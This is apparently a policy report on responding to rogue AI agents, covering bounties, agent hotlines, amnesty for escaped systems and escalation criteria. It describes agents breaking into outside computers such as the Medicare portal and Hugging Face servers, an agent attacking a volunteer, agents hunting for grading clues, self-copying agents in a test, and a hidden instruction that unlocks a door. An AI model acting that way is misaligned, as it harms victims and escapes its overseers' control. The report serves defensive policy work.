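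Paying informants earlier might help. Most American whistleblower programmes pay only when a criminal case is completely over. A new one for fraud pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as a tip leads to charges, and the informant may still earn a larger reward later, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026). The programme is too new to have shown results, but it addresses a weakness of the cybercrime offers, where informants may face years of risk before learning whether they will be paid.

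The capture of Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, is one of the best-known successes of Rewards for Justice. In February 1995 a student in Islamabad whom Yousef had tried to recruit told American officials where Yousef was staying, and Pakistani and American agents arrested Yousef at a guesthouse. The informant received $2 million. Like the people who identified Jaschan, he knew the suspect personally. The United States also resettled him and his family somewhere safe, and the Pakistani authorities were willing to make the arrest.

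A suspect's colleague in St Petersburg may know just as much. But since 2022 Russia has punished secret cooperation with a foreign government against the country's security with up to eight years in prison, and treason can bring a life sentence. The informant would probably have to leave Russia to collect the $10 million safely. Even with the suspect's address, American police could do little until the suspect travelled abroad.

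## Would a bounty on an AI system work?

As of early December 2026, no government or international body appears to have offered a reward for finding or stopping a rogue AI system. The US State Department's rewards for information about hackers come closest, but they only cover individuals. The department could therefore pay someone for naming the person behind an AI agent, but probably not for giving the address of a server where the agent was running with nobody controlling it.

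Existing AI bounties pay people to test AI systems. In late 2024 AISI invited the public to design tests for AI models and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for each successful test. Google rewards people who report "rogue actions", which OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes as flaws in AI products, such as a hidden instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists an American measure that directs the Defense Department to develop a bug bounty for AI products.

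Bug bounties pay people to report faults in a system whose owner wants to know about them and can fix them. A bounty on a rogue AI system would have to work even if the system had no such owner, or had one who preferred to keep the problem quiet.

### What an informant could supply

An informant could supply the location of a copy, the name of its operator or host, an insider's evidence of what happened, or proof that a copy is gone. The value of each depends on who can still stop the system.

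| What the informant supplies | Proof needed | Developer can still switch the system off | Downloaded model | Copies that keep themselves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a copy | An internet address with times, and activity that matches the incident | Little use, since the developer can find its own copies | Useful only for the copy doing harm | Very useful |
| Identity of the operator or host | Account, payment or login records that a second party can confirm | Useful if the developer hasn't noticed or hasn't come forward | Very useful | Useful for the host; there may be no operator |
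| Evidence from an insider | Original logs or messages, and an account of how the person got them | Very useful | Useful if several people ran the copy | Useful only about whoever first launched it |
| Verified removal | The host's confirmation, a saved image of the machine and a period of monitoring | Unnecessary, since the developer can do it | Open to fraud | Open to fraud |

In every serious incident publicly documented so far, the developer or tester could still stop the agents, so a bounty for locating copies would have achieved little. Victims mostly needed to know whose agents they were dealing with. The moderator of the German wiki waited three months to find out, and outside researchers worked out whose agents they were without a reward.

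Evidence from inside OpenAI would have been more useful. The company's security team had documented the Medicare break-in 29 days before OpenAI told Australia. An employee who expected a reward might have told the Australian government sooner, and research on corporate fraud suggests that money persuades some insiders to speak. A law requiring the company to report would be cheaper, but a reward could still help if the company broke it.

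An insider can also supply evidence that nobody else has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The developer's employees may be able to read it, if the company has kept it. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Good records would help investigators check what both the informant and the company tell them.

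A bounty on a downloaded model would have to target one particular copy. If a government paid for the location of any copy of Qwen3.6-27B, it would receive thousands of reports about people using the model lawfully. An informant would need evidence tying a copy to the harm, such as the agent's instructions, its memory or data it took from a victim.

Removal is the hardest result to prove, because a bounty hunter who shows that a file is no longer on a disk still can't show that they didn't keep another copy.

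### Paying for each copy

Suppose a government pays $1,000 for each copy that someone removes, and starting a copy costs $50. A dishonest claimant can start 100 copies for $5,000, delete them and collect $100,000. The claimant would break even if the government accepted only five of the 100 claims. Claimants could earn more by starting more copies, so the bounty could increase the number of copies it was meant to reduce.

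A bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi gave people a reason to let rats breed. French officials had built a large sewer system under the city's French quarter, and rats multiplied in it. In 1902, during a worldwide plague pandemic, the officials offered one cent for each rat killed and accepted the tail as proof. Reported kills between April and June reached the hundreds of thousands. Then officials began to notice live rats without tails. Some rat catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed, and the government cancelled the bounty. The historian Michael Vann first published an article on the episode in 2003, according to his interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The evidence is much weaker for a more famous story about people breeding cobras for a bounty in British India.

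A bounty on software would be easier to cheat than a bounty on rats. Rats take weeks to breed, while a person with a script can start 100 copies of a model in an afternoon. A claimant might not even need to run the model, because they could forge the logs.

The fraud requires the model's weights, however, so a payment per copy is most open to abuse with an open-weight model. Authorities also have the fewest other ways to find copies of such a model.

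Changing the price doesn't solve the problem. To make the fraud unprofitable, the government would have to pay less than $50 per copy. But if an honest hunter has to do $500 worth of work to find a real copy, the bounty must be more than $500 to make the search worthwhile.

Fines could, in theory, make false claims unprofitable. If investigators catch one false claim in five and refuse to pay it, the claimant receives an average of $800 per copy and spends $50. A fine of more than $3,750 for each false copy they catch would turn the average profit of $750 into a loss. But authorities can collect fines only from people whom they can identify and whose bank accounts they can reach, and many informants will come forward only if they can stay anonymous.

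### Ten thousand tips

Suppose the reward brings in 10,000 tips, of which 1 per cent are genuine. An analyst's check passes 90 per cent of the genuine tips and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Stage | Genuine tips | False tips | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check of the same quality | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

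After the first check, only 90 of the 585 remaining tips are genuine, because so many of the original tips were false. If police had the hosts disconnect all 585 servers, they would cut off 495 innocent customers, possibly including a hospital. They would also miss the ten genuine tips that the check rejected.

The second check helps a great deal, but only if it uses different evidence. If one analyst believes a forged log, another probably will too. The host could provide a better test, because its staff can see what the machine is doing and when the customer rented it. A tip that passes the first check therefore justifies contacting the host and having it preserve the data, but usually not disconnecting the customer.

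Realistically, only a small share of tips might be genuine. Curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had a bug bounty until January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the rewards after AI-written reports of imaginary flaws overwhelmed the small team that had to check them. In 2025 he estimated that only about one submission in 20 described a real vulnerability. OpenAI received 1,500 entries in a 2022 contest for feedback on ChatGPT and awarded 20 prizes, according to Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties*. One researcher thought none of the entries taught OpenAI's staff much, mainly because of mistakes in the contest's design.

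A reward encourages false tips. If the reward is $10,000 and a false tip has a 5 per cent chance of passing the authorities' check, sending one is worth $500 on average. An AI model can write thousands of them for very little money. A second, independent check with the same pass rate would reduce the average value to $25. Alternatively, the authorities could require a deposit and keep it if the tip proved false. With one check, a deposit of about $530 would make false tips unprofitable, but it would also deter honest people who have little money or aren't sure what they saw.

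False tips can also harm the people they name. A company might accuse a competitor, or someone might plant a rogue agent's files on an enemy's server and report the server. An honest informant could also be wrong, for instance by believing an agent that misidentifies itself. Authorities should keep suspects' names private until a host or another independent source has confirmed the tip.

### What hunters might do to win the money

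A reward for results would tempt some people to break into servers. A bounty hunter who enters a Finnish server to delete the agent means to get in and knows that the owner hasn't given permission, so prosecutors would have no trouble proving intent. The hunter could be the easiest person involved to convict, since prosecutors may struggle to prove intent against a company whose agent broke into a computer unprompted.

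A bounty hunter's good motives offer limited legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But that policy covers testing for security flaws and fixing them, and it doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries, such as Finland. The country offering the reward couldn't give a hunter permission to act there either. If it directed a hunter to break into a particular server, the break-in might count as the country's own act under international law, subject to the same limits as its police. Paying for any result, regardless of how the hunter achieved it, might avoid this legal problem, but it would still encourage people to do things the police aren't allowed to do.

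A bill that US Representative David Schweikert introduced in 2025 would let the president authorise private parties to pursue foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers to attack enemy ships. Most of the major naval powers gave up privateering in 1856, partly because privateers were hard to control. A bounty hunter who attacked a foreign hospital's server, mistaking it for the AI agent's, could cause an outage and a diplomatic dispute.

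Bounty hunters could also destroy evidence. If they are paid when a copy disappears, the quickest way to collect is to wipe the disk, which may hold the only record of where the agent sent other copies. Even a careful hunter leaves traces in the logs, and a defence lawyer could later argue that the hunter did the damage. The authorities could reduce this risk by paying for the address of the machine running the copy and leaving the hosting provider to pause the machine and save its memory.

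A public offer might also warn the system. OpenAI's agents looked for clues about how they would be graded, so an agent might well read a reward notice that mentioned it. If the notice listed the account names and phrases investigators were searching for, the agent could stop using them. Investigators could publish only a description of the harm and give the technical details to hosts in confidence, but the public would then have less idea what to look for. Secrecy matters less when the developer can switch the system off before the notice appears.

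The claimants could also be AI agents. They would be good at some of this work, and a German researcher has already used his own agent to trace the OpenAI agents to other websites. But an agent told to earn as many rewards as possible could forge logs, break into servers or start new copies of the system in order to report them. A sensible rule would be to pay only a named person or company that accepts legal responsibility for how its agent found the information. This would exclude anonymous claims by agents, which is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping a rogue system from collecting rewards to pay for its own servers.

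### A narrower offer

A bounty that pays only for information removes the reason to wipe disks and much of the reason to break into computers. It doesn't stop people from making copies of the system, because a claimant could spend $50 to start one and then report its address for $1,000.

A single payment for the first verified report about a system works better than a payment for each copy found, because someone who starts 100 copies can collect only once. If the report must also match unpublished details of a real attack, a copy started just to claim the bounty earns nothing. After the first payment, however, nobody has a financial reason to look for the remaining copies. The authorities could pay security companies by the hour to find those, since an hourly fee doesn't depend on how many copies they report. They may work slowly, but that is easier to manage than fraud.

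Licensed hunters would solve some other problems. Rethink Priorities suggested that AI developers invite trusted testers, give them more access than the public has and offer prizes of up to $100,000. A government could similarly share its confidential list of clues with a few vetted firms. The firms would need insurance and would lose their licences if they broke into a computer without permission. They would probably send far fewer false tips than the public, but they would miss what a colleague or an unhappy employee knows.

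Licences would also need to limit what bounty hunters may keep. Rethink Priorities warns that as AI systems become more capable, people searching for dangerous behaviour may produce it themselves, including a system that copies itself without help. A hunter who captures a self-copying agent and runs it in a home laboratory could release it again.

In the hypothetical hospital case, Brazil could combine these ideas by offering one payment to the first person who identifies the agent's operator. Claimants would have to describe something in the hospitals' logs that the police had not published, such as the order in which the agent changed the passwords. They would send their evidence to the police and leave the server alone. An employee of the Canadian company could easily qualify, as could someone at the Finnish host with lawful access to the records, but a stranger who had started a fresh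 copy of the agent could not.

But Finland's authorities could probably end that incident faster by asking the host who was renting the server than by offering a reward. The host would know within minutes. A bounty is more useful when the host refuses to answer, the customer used a false name, or the company's managers are hiding what happened.

### Making developers pay for the rewards

Under a fine-insured bounty system, the offender's fine funds the reward, and potential offenders must carry insurance that will pay the fine. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea to enforce criminal law in general. Extinction Bounties, a website that publishes proposals for reducing catastrophic risks, advocates applying it to the developers of dangerous AI.

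Suppose the law fines a developer $50 million if its poor precautions let its agent break into outside computers, and gives $10 million of the fine to an employee who proves the violation. The developer's insurer would have to pay the fine, so it would want to inspect the developer's controls before selling a policy. If the insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a violation each year, it will charge at least $500,000 a year to cover that risk. Better monitoring that halved the risk would save the developer about $250,000 a year.

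Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* argues that this would turn insurers into regulators that react quickly to new technology, because their own money is at stake. Colleagues would also watch one another, since any of them could claim the reward. Elsewhere, Extinction Bounties suggests that bounty hunters would watch anyone an insurer had dropped especially closely. Building advanced AI takes a lot of equipment and many specialists, so a developer would find it hard to hide a violation from everyone.

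Such a system could have helped with the Medicare break-in. An insurer facing a large fine would have had a strong reason to demand that OpenAI check its training runs sooner. After the company found the intrusion, everyone there who knew about it would have known that a colleague could report it first.

The developer might try to buy the informant's silence. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives an example with a $50 million fine and a $10 million reward, in which the developer offers the informant $15 million to say nothing. Both sides would gain from any payment between $10 million and $50 million. But if five employees could each claim the reward, the developer would have to offer each of them more than $10 million, and the total would exceed the fine. Collusion is therefore most likely when only one or two people have the evidence.

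Staff who fear an informer may also stop writing down safety problems. That would do serious harm, because investigators rely on those records and colleagues need them to prevent the next incident. Rules that require developers to keep logs would help, as long as an outside body checks that the logs are complete.

Extinction Bounties notes that offenders might sometimes have reason to report themselves under such a system. If the informant received the whole fine, an offender who reported first would pay the money to itself and lose nothing. If the reward were one-fifth of a $50 million fine, an uninsured developer that reported itself would still lose $40 million, so it would have some reason to report quickly and a much stronger reason to prevent the violation. But a developer whose insurer paid the full fine could make $10 million by reporting its own violation. To prevent this, insurers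 would have to exclude such claims, or the law would have to bar offenders from collecting the reward.

The website's definition of the offence is a weakness. The site suggests leaving the details of what counts as dangerous AI "a little fuzzy", but its page on objections warns that huge fines for poorly defined violations could frighten researchers away from useful work, including safety research. The objection is the better argument, because an insurer can't price the risk of an undefined offence and a court would be reluctant to impose such a large fine for one. Unauthorised entry into another organisation's computer would be a much clearer offence than developing AI that is too powerful.

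Fine-insured bounties are much less useful for catching a system with no owner. There is nobody to fine and no insurer to pay the fine, so a government would have to fund the reward. The system also has no colleagues who might inform on it. If copies of the system came from a known developer's model, a fine on that developer might fund a reward for tracing them back to it, but the copies would still be running. With an open-weight model, the responsible person may be an individual with no insurance and little money. Requiring everyone who downloads a model to buy insurance would be very hard to enforce.

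The approach is also hard to enforce across borders. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* acknowledges that developers could move to countries without such fines. It proposes a treaty, a smaller coalition of countries or, failing those, US enforcement against anyone who does business with Americans. US enforcement might work on a company that needs American customers and banks. It would do little against a host that has neither, and a self-running system would most likely find a safe haven with that kind of host.

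### Hotlines for AI agents

Another AI agent may be the first to see an agent misbehave, and it doesn't need to be paid to report it. In September 2026, two services began accepting reports from agents about other agents' misbehavior, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026).

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, built the first hotline, called AI Contact Hotline. Begeek's *Des hotlines pour que les IA puissent dénoncer d’autres IA* (2026) explains how it works. Many agents run in closed environments where they can only use the internet to request web pages. To use the hotline, an agent writes its message into the address of the page it requests, and the hotline's server receives it. The OpenAI agents that took over the German wiki posted their messages with the same kind of request.

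The other service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. An agent can send a report with a single command, without a browser or an email address. Humans can use it too, and reports can be public.

It is unclear whether agents will use these hotlines during a serious incident. Thousands of agents were running during the Hugging Face attack. According to a member of the AI Village project quoted by Begeek, only about five or six considered raising the alarm, and none did. The hotlines didn't exist then, so this doesn't show that agents would ignore them, but it suggests that hotlines alone won't be enough. Developers would probably have to tell agents when to report and train them to do it.

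Developers may also have good reasons to block an outside hotline. An agent that can put a warning into a web address can also put stolen data there. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, so agents in training there can't reach either service. An internal hotline would avoid this problem, but the company would control the reports and may not want to pass on embarrassing ones. Giving an independent body access to the internal hotline would be better.

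Agents could send false reports, by mistake or to disrupt honest agents, and the calculation for the 10,000 tips applies to their reports as much as to people's. A report would still justify reading an agent's logs, which a developer can do quickly, but it would be poor grounds for shutting down somebody else's server.

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, objects that training agents to watch one another could establish bad norms and lead towards an automated surveillance state. He would prefer to give agents examples of good cooperation. His concern is fair for agents that report on people, but weaker for agents that report another agent for attacking a company's computers, because the developer ought to be watching that agent anyway. The two approaches are also compatible, since an agent that cooperates well with other agents might still report one that breaks into a hospital's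 computers.

### Amnesty for a system that comes forward

A more speculative proposal would offer an amnesty to an AI system that reveals itself. The amnesty is meant for a system that has its own goals, possesses its own code and can keep itself running without a human operator. To be allowed to keep running, the system would have to obey the law and cooperate with people. It couldn't obtain money or computing power by fraud, theft or hacking.

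Supporters of an amnesty argue that any system able to qualify for one could already survive as a fugitive, and that it has every reason to hide if the only alternative is deletion. An amnesty might lead it to come forward early, when the authorities could still learn how it escaped and watch what it did. Supporters also expect that such a system would probably be weaker than the leading developers' best models, so tolerating it would be less risky than it might seem.

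The main practical difficulty with the amnesty is that the authorities could not tell whether the system had complied with the terms. One copy could register while others stayed hidden on other people's machines. The system would also have little reason to trust the authorities. A later government could cancel the amnesty, and countries that had never agreed to it could still try to delete the copies on their territory.

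A standing amnesty could also encourage escapes. A model still under its developer's control might have learned from its training data that systems that escape can gain legal protection. The amnesty would then reward the problem it was meant to solve, as the Hanoi bounty did. Limiting it to systems that escaped before a certain date would help, but governments that offer repeated tax amnesties have found that some people wait for the next one.

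The proposal leaves lawmakers to decide whether a system with legal existence could lobby politicians, choose the country with the most convenient laws or exploit legal loopholes on a large scale. No known system is in a position to accept the offer, since developers or testers could still switch off the agents in the 2026 incidents.

Leniency for people would be useful much sooner. Someone who launches an agent, loses control of it and fears prosecution may delete the records and hope that nobody traces the agent back to them. That person knows which model the agent uses, what instructions it had and which accounts pay for its servers. Promising reduced penalties to anyone who reports within, say, 24 hours and hands over those details could give investigators most of what they would otherwise have to buy with a bounty.

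## When should an AI incident trigger an international response?

Officials have to decide that an incident is serious enough to involve other countries before they can arrange a joint takedown or ask a foreign host to pause a server. If they wait for proof that AI caused the harm, they may lose the chance to contain it, but deciding earlier means acting on weak evidence. The proof is usually in the developer's logs. OpenAI took almost two months to find it in the Medicare case, while copies of the AI in the Palisade test crossed four countries in under three hours.

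A low threshold also has drawbacks. Officials who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, and a company that expects each report to trigger an international alarm has a reason to report fewer problems. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, records both worries. It says that broad definitions of an incident produce too much noise, although narrow ones exclude near misses and early warnings. Participants also thought that punitive rules discourage disclosure, but that purely voluntary reporting leaves serious harms unreported.

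How sure officials need to be depends on what they are about to do. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, *L* the extra loss from failing to act on a real one, and *p* the probability that the alarm is real. Acting is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

A single threshold for every kind of response would be a mistake. Suppose that warning other governments costs $20,000 in staff time if the alarm is false, and that failing to warn them of a real incident costs $2 million. Officials should then send the warning if they think there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the incident is real. But if shutting down a cloud region costs $500 million when the alarm is false, and failing to shut it down in a real incident costs $1 billion, they should be at least a third sure before doing so. These numbers are invented, and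 the calculations leave out the trust that officials lose with each false alarm.

### Eight criteria for escalation

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, chosen from 27 candidates found in AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as public health and finance. Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

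**1. Causation.** Assessors record whether AI was part of the chain of events and how confident they are (high, medium or low). A suspected AI incident goes forward even at low confidence, while investigators look for better evidence. Assessors drop an incident only if they are reasonably confident that AI played no part. Proving intent is the main obstacle to a hacking prosecution, but assessors never have to establish it because it is rarely known early on.

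**2. Scope.** Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The framework adds no exclusions of its own.

**3. Immediate escalation.** Three events escalate before anyone has confirmed harm:

- An AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone, or the system itself, takes the weights of a dangerous model out of the developer's control, and nobody has confirmed that they are contained.
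- The developer has no confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.

This list is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, even if few people are ill. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that nobody can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but never learn what the thief did with them.

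The question about control is badly worded for open-weight models, because their developers can't shut down downloaded copies. Taken literally, it would require assessors to escalate any incident involving such a copy, even a minor one such as a customer-service chatbot insulting someone. Assessors would do better to ask whether the operator, the host or anyone else responsible can stop the system.

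**4. Patterns.** Several small incidents may have one cause. Assessors look for related incidents within about 30 days if the systems share a technical component, such as a model, and within about 60 days if people used different systems in similar ways. They look back about 90 days if the same behaviour appears independently in different models, since such links take longer to notice. If they find related incidents, they assess the combined harm.

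**5. Severity.** The harm must fall into one of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. Assessors grade it as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. In the longer version of the framework, severe harm (Level 4) in any category is enough to escalate. The shorter version also requires the harm to be spreading across borders.

**6. Spread across borders.** An incident escalates when harm is confirmed in two countries, apparently however small the harm is. If harm is confirmed in only one country but the incident is still spreading abroad, it escalates when containing it requires action in another country or when the spreading harm is irreversible. Otherwise, it triggers an alert.

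**7. Irreversible harm.** An incident that has stopped spreading may still have left permanent damage that affects other countries. Assessors estimate the share of the damage that nobody can undo, *D*, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). They estimate it separately for stopping the process, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is also 1 for the technology and society. The first decision uses the highest value of *D* that fits the early evidence, because officials can downgrade an incident later but can't recover lost time. But early evidence often rules out very little, so this rule could make many ordinary break-ins look permanent.

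**8. Near misses.** An incident that nearly caused severe harm triggers an alert if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries.

### How well did it work on real incidents?

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change. Assessors escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The framework worked best on single, severe events in which AI played a clear role, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries.

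The test case closest to a rogue system was an agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 it researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Nobody had identified its operator or its model, so its developer was unknown. The assessors nevertheless decided that the developer could still intervene, so they did not escalate the incident immediately and it ended as an alert. That seems a generous reading of "confirmed ability".

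Harm spread over many people was harder to classify. At its peak, xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, each a fairly small incident under the framework. The case escalated once the assessors combined the images, but the two versions of the research give different reasons. The shorter version attributes the escalation to the images' combined severity, while the longer one reports that no category reached Level 4 and that cross-border spread caused the escalation. Officials in different countries who had to work quickly would probably disagree more often.

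The assessors discarded the most severe incident in the set, Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, because they applied existing legal exclusions for military systems. They suggest at least referring such cases to another body.

The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, and Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with outside officials and companies as a further check. Testing the criteria on ten prominent cases also can't show how many false alarms they would produce among thousands of minor ones. The more useful finding is that developers usually see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, while the people who could judge the harm don't know that anything has happened.

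### Would the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents have escalated?

The tests took place before the summer of 2026. The table applies the same criteria to the two best-documented incidents since then, using what is publicly known now.

| Criterion | Hugging Face attack | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Yes, with high confidence once OpenAI disclosed it | Yes, with high confidence, because OpenAI reported it |
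| 2. In scope? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Immediate escalation? | No, though this was unclear at the time | No; OpenAI controlled the agent, which had left the server |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Probably | Probably |
| 5. Severe harm? | Probably not; the full damage is not public | No, on the published account |
| 6. Spread across borders? | Not confirmed | Harm in Australia only |
| 7. Irreversible harm abroad? | Unclear; depends on whose data the agents copied | None known |
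| 8. Near miss? | Yes; altered public files could have reached users worldwide | Unclear; depends on whether the server offered a way to reach patient records |
| **Result if assessed alone** | Alert | Alert or discard |
| **Result if assessed together** | Escalate | Escalate |

The Hugging Face result would have been different during the attack. On 12 July the company didn't know whose agents were on its servers, so it could not have confirmed that anyone could stop them. A strict assessor would have escalated immediately. An assessor who followed the reasoning in the MJ Rathbun case would have continued to the later criteria, but might still have escalated at the seventh, because nobody could yet rule out that the agents had tampered with files downloaded worldwide. Forensic checks later found no tampering with those files, and officials could then have downgraded the incident to an alert.

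It is odd that the framework could exclude the Medicare case, in which an American company's agent broke into a foreign government's server. The framework counts the countries where harm occurred but not the country where the agent was running. Australia needed OpenAI's records no matter how minor the harm was. Gomez and colleagues partly recognise the problem, since they recommend that countries agree in advance how to coordinate when an incident begins in one country and is discovered in another.

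Both incidents escalate if assessors treat them as one pattern, because harm is then confirmed in both the United States and Australia. The case for doing so is good but not conclusive. Both involved OpenAI agents that broke into outside computers to complete a task, but the public record doesn't establish that they ran on the same model. The agent entered the Medicare portal 21 days before the first Hugging Face credentials turned up, which is within even the 30-day window. But when Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, the Hugging Face attack had been over for 64 days. If assessors count back from the day they make their decision, only the 90-day window still connects the incidents. The framework doesn't clearly specify which way to count, and it has no way to reopen a window when evidence arrives late.

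The agents' visits to three other Australian websites would not have been enough to escalate the case, because even confirmed breaches of all three would not have shown harm in a second country. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on 24 September that the sites were potentially compromised. By 12 August OpenAI had records of both the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, and probably nobody else could have connected them.

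Both attacks had ended by August, so escalating then would not have contained anything. It would mainly have helped by prompting other governments to check their own logs and ask OpenAI for a list of affected sites, which an alert could have done with much less alarm.

### What have governments prepared?

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and describe what to do in the prevention, early warning, response and recovery phases.

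This gives Chinese officials an established emergency system, which should save time. But Zhang and colleagues consider the preparations underdeveloped and find that China's AI rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that developers commit in advance to taking specific precautions once a model becomes dangerously capable. That could prevent some emergencies, but it wouldn't determine who contacts foreign governments during one. Guidelines for service providers would also be of limited use against copies that have no provider.

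In a 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold anywhere for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and a set of warning signs, track computing resources and consider mandatory reporting. They also recommended that developers write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures they could apply quickly. They warned that standard tools such as firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

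Australia may set a low threshold for reporting. Bot Mutiny quotes the rapid review's third recommendation, which suggests that mandatory reports could cover "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Neither phrase requires harm to anyone, so a rule with that wording could cover the Medicare break-in. PM&C lists the parts of the Australian government responsible for each kind of hazard. An agent that locks doctors out of patient records creates both a cyber incident and a health emergency, so a plan organised by hazard needs a rule for who leads when hazards overlap.

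Countries also know little about one another's ability to respond. Under the World Health Organization's rules, 196 states report every year on 15 capacities for handling disease outbreaks. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar self-assessment for AI, covering matters such as technical staff and how far essential services depend on AI. The results would help officials decide whether to send a country a warning or a team of engineers, if governments reported their weaknesses honestly.

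### What happened in a simulated crisis

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. The teams had to check the intelligence, agree on a proportionate response and coordinate with agencies that had different priorities.

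One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that any plan could cover them all. The organisers thought existing crisis response methods might not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI incidents. The exercise is fairly weak evidence, because the organisers did not publish how long decisions took or where the teams went wrong. The scenario also combined several crises, so China may have contributed as much to the confusion as AI did.

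The experts at the London meeting described a similar problem inside organisations. Many have never tested their response plans, and staff may have forgotten their training or learned outdated procedures. Aviation and nuclear operators, by contrast, must hold regular exercises. The Future Society warns that uncertainty about who is in charge wastes critical time.

### Who should declare an emergency?

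Developers have the best information about an incident but a strong interest in calling it minor. AI safety institutes have technical experts but generally no enforcement powers, and some participants in London feared that giving the institutes such powers would end the access companies now grant them voluntarily. Regulators can issue orders but often lack the expertise to interpret what a developer tells them. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who would have to rely on others for the technical facts.

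The experts also disagreed about how much evidence to require. Supporters of precaution argued that some harms spread quickly and can't be undone, so companies should identify likely incidents and plan for them before deploying an AI system. Others replied that such requirements are speculative and burdensome, and that governments should build up their response as real incidents show what is needed. The incidents of 2026 weaken the second position, because agents have now broken into outside computers several times, but they don't establish how soon a government should cut off a network.

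The Future Society recommends emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and a named leader. A sensible version would separate warnings from orders. Any victim, host, developer or government could send a warning on slight evidence, without proving that AI was responsible. Only a government could order a shutdown, and only on its own territory. It would need stronger evidence for shutdowns that could do more harm.

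Two governments with the same evidence could still reasonably disagree about whether to act. In the hospital example, Brazil suffers if the agent keeps running, while the Finnish host's other customers suffer if the authorities close the data centre by mistake. Finland will therefore want to be much more certain than Brazil that the alarm is real before acting. More evidence may not arrive in time to settle the disagreement. Brazil might persuade Finland sooner by promising to compensate the host's customers if the alarm turns out to be false.

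## What could international institutions do?

If Brazil wants a server in Finland disconnected and Finland hesitates, no international body can resolve the dispute within hours. Only the UN Security Council can give orders that bind every government, and it has no engineers to carry them out. Other bodies can pass on warnings, bring officials together or recommend what to do. A national government, or a company on its territory, always has to disconnect the server itself.

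This has mattered little in the serious incidents publicly documented so far, because the developers or testers could switch off their own agents. International bodies would have much more to do if copies of an agent kept themselves running in many countries. Suppose the agent from the hospital case has rented servers under false names in twelve countries, and one of those countries ignores every request to stop it.

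### What the existing bodies could do

Interpol connects the police of 196 countries through a secure, round-the-clock network, but it cannot arrest anyone. Through a Red Notice, it asks police everywhere to find and provisionally arrest a named person, and each country decides how much legal weight to give the notice. Interpol cannot issue a Red Notice for a program. It also has notices that warn of dangerous objects or describe criminals' methods. It could use these to send the agent's account names and internet addresses to police around the world, though no police force would have to act on them.

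Europol, the EU's police agency, works more closely with investigators and helps them plan joint operations such as Endgame. EU law leaves arrests and searches to national police. Since 2019, Europol has had an emergency protocol for large cross-border cyberattacks, but the protocol covers only suspected crimes and excludes human error and system failure. The emergency response might therefore have to end, as a criminal investigation might, once police found that an agent's escape was an accident.

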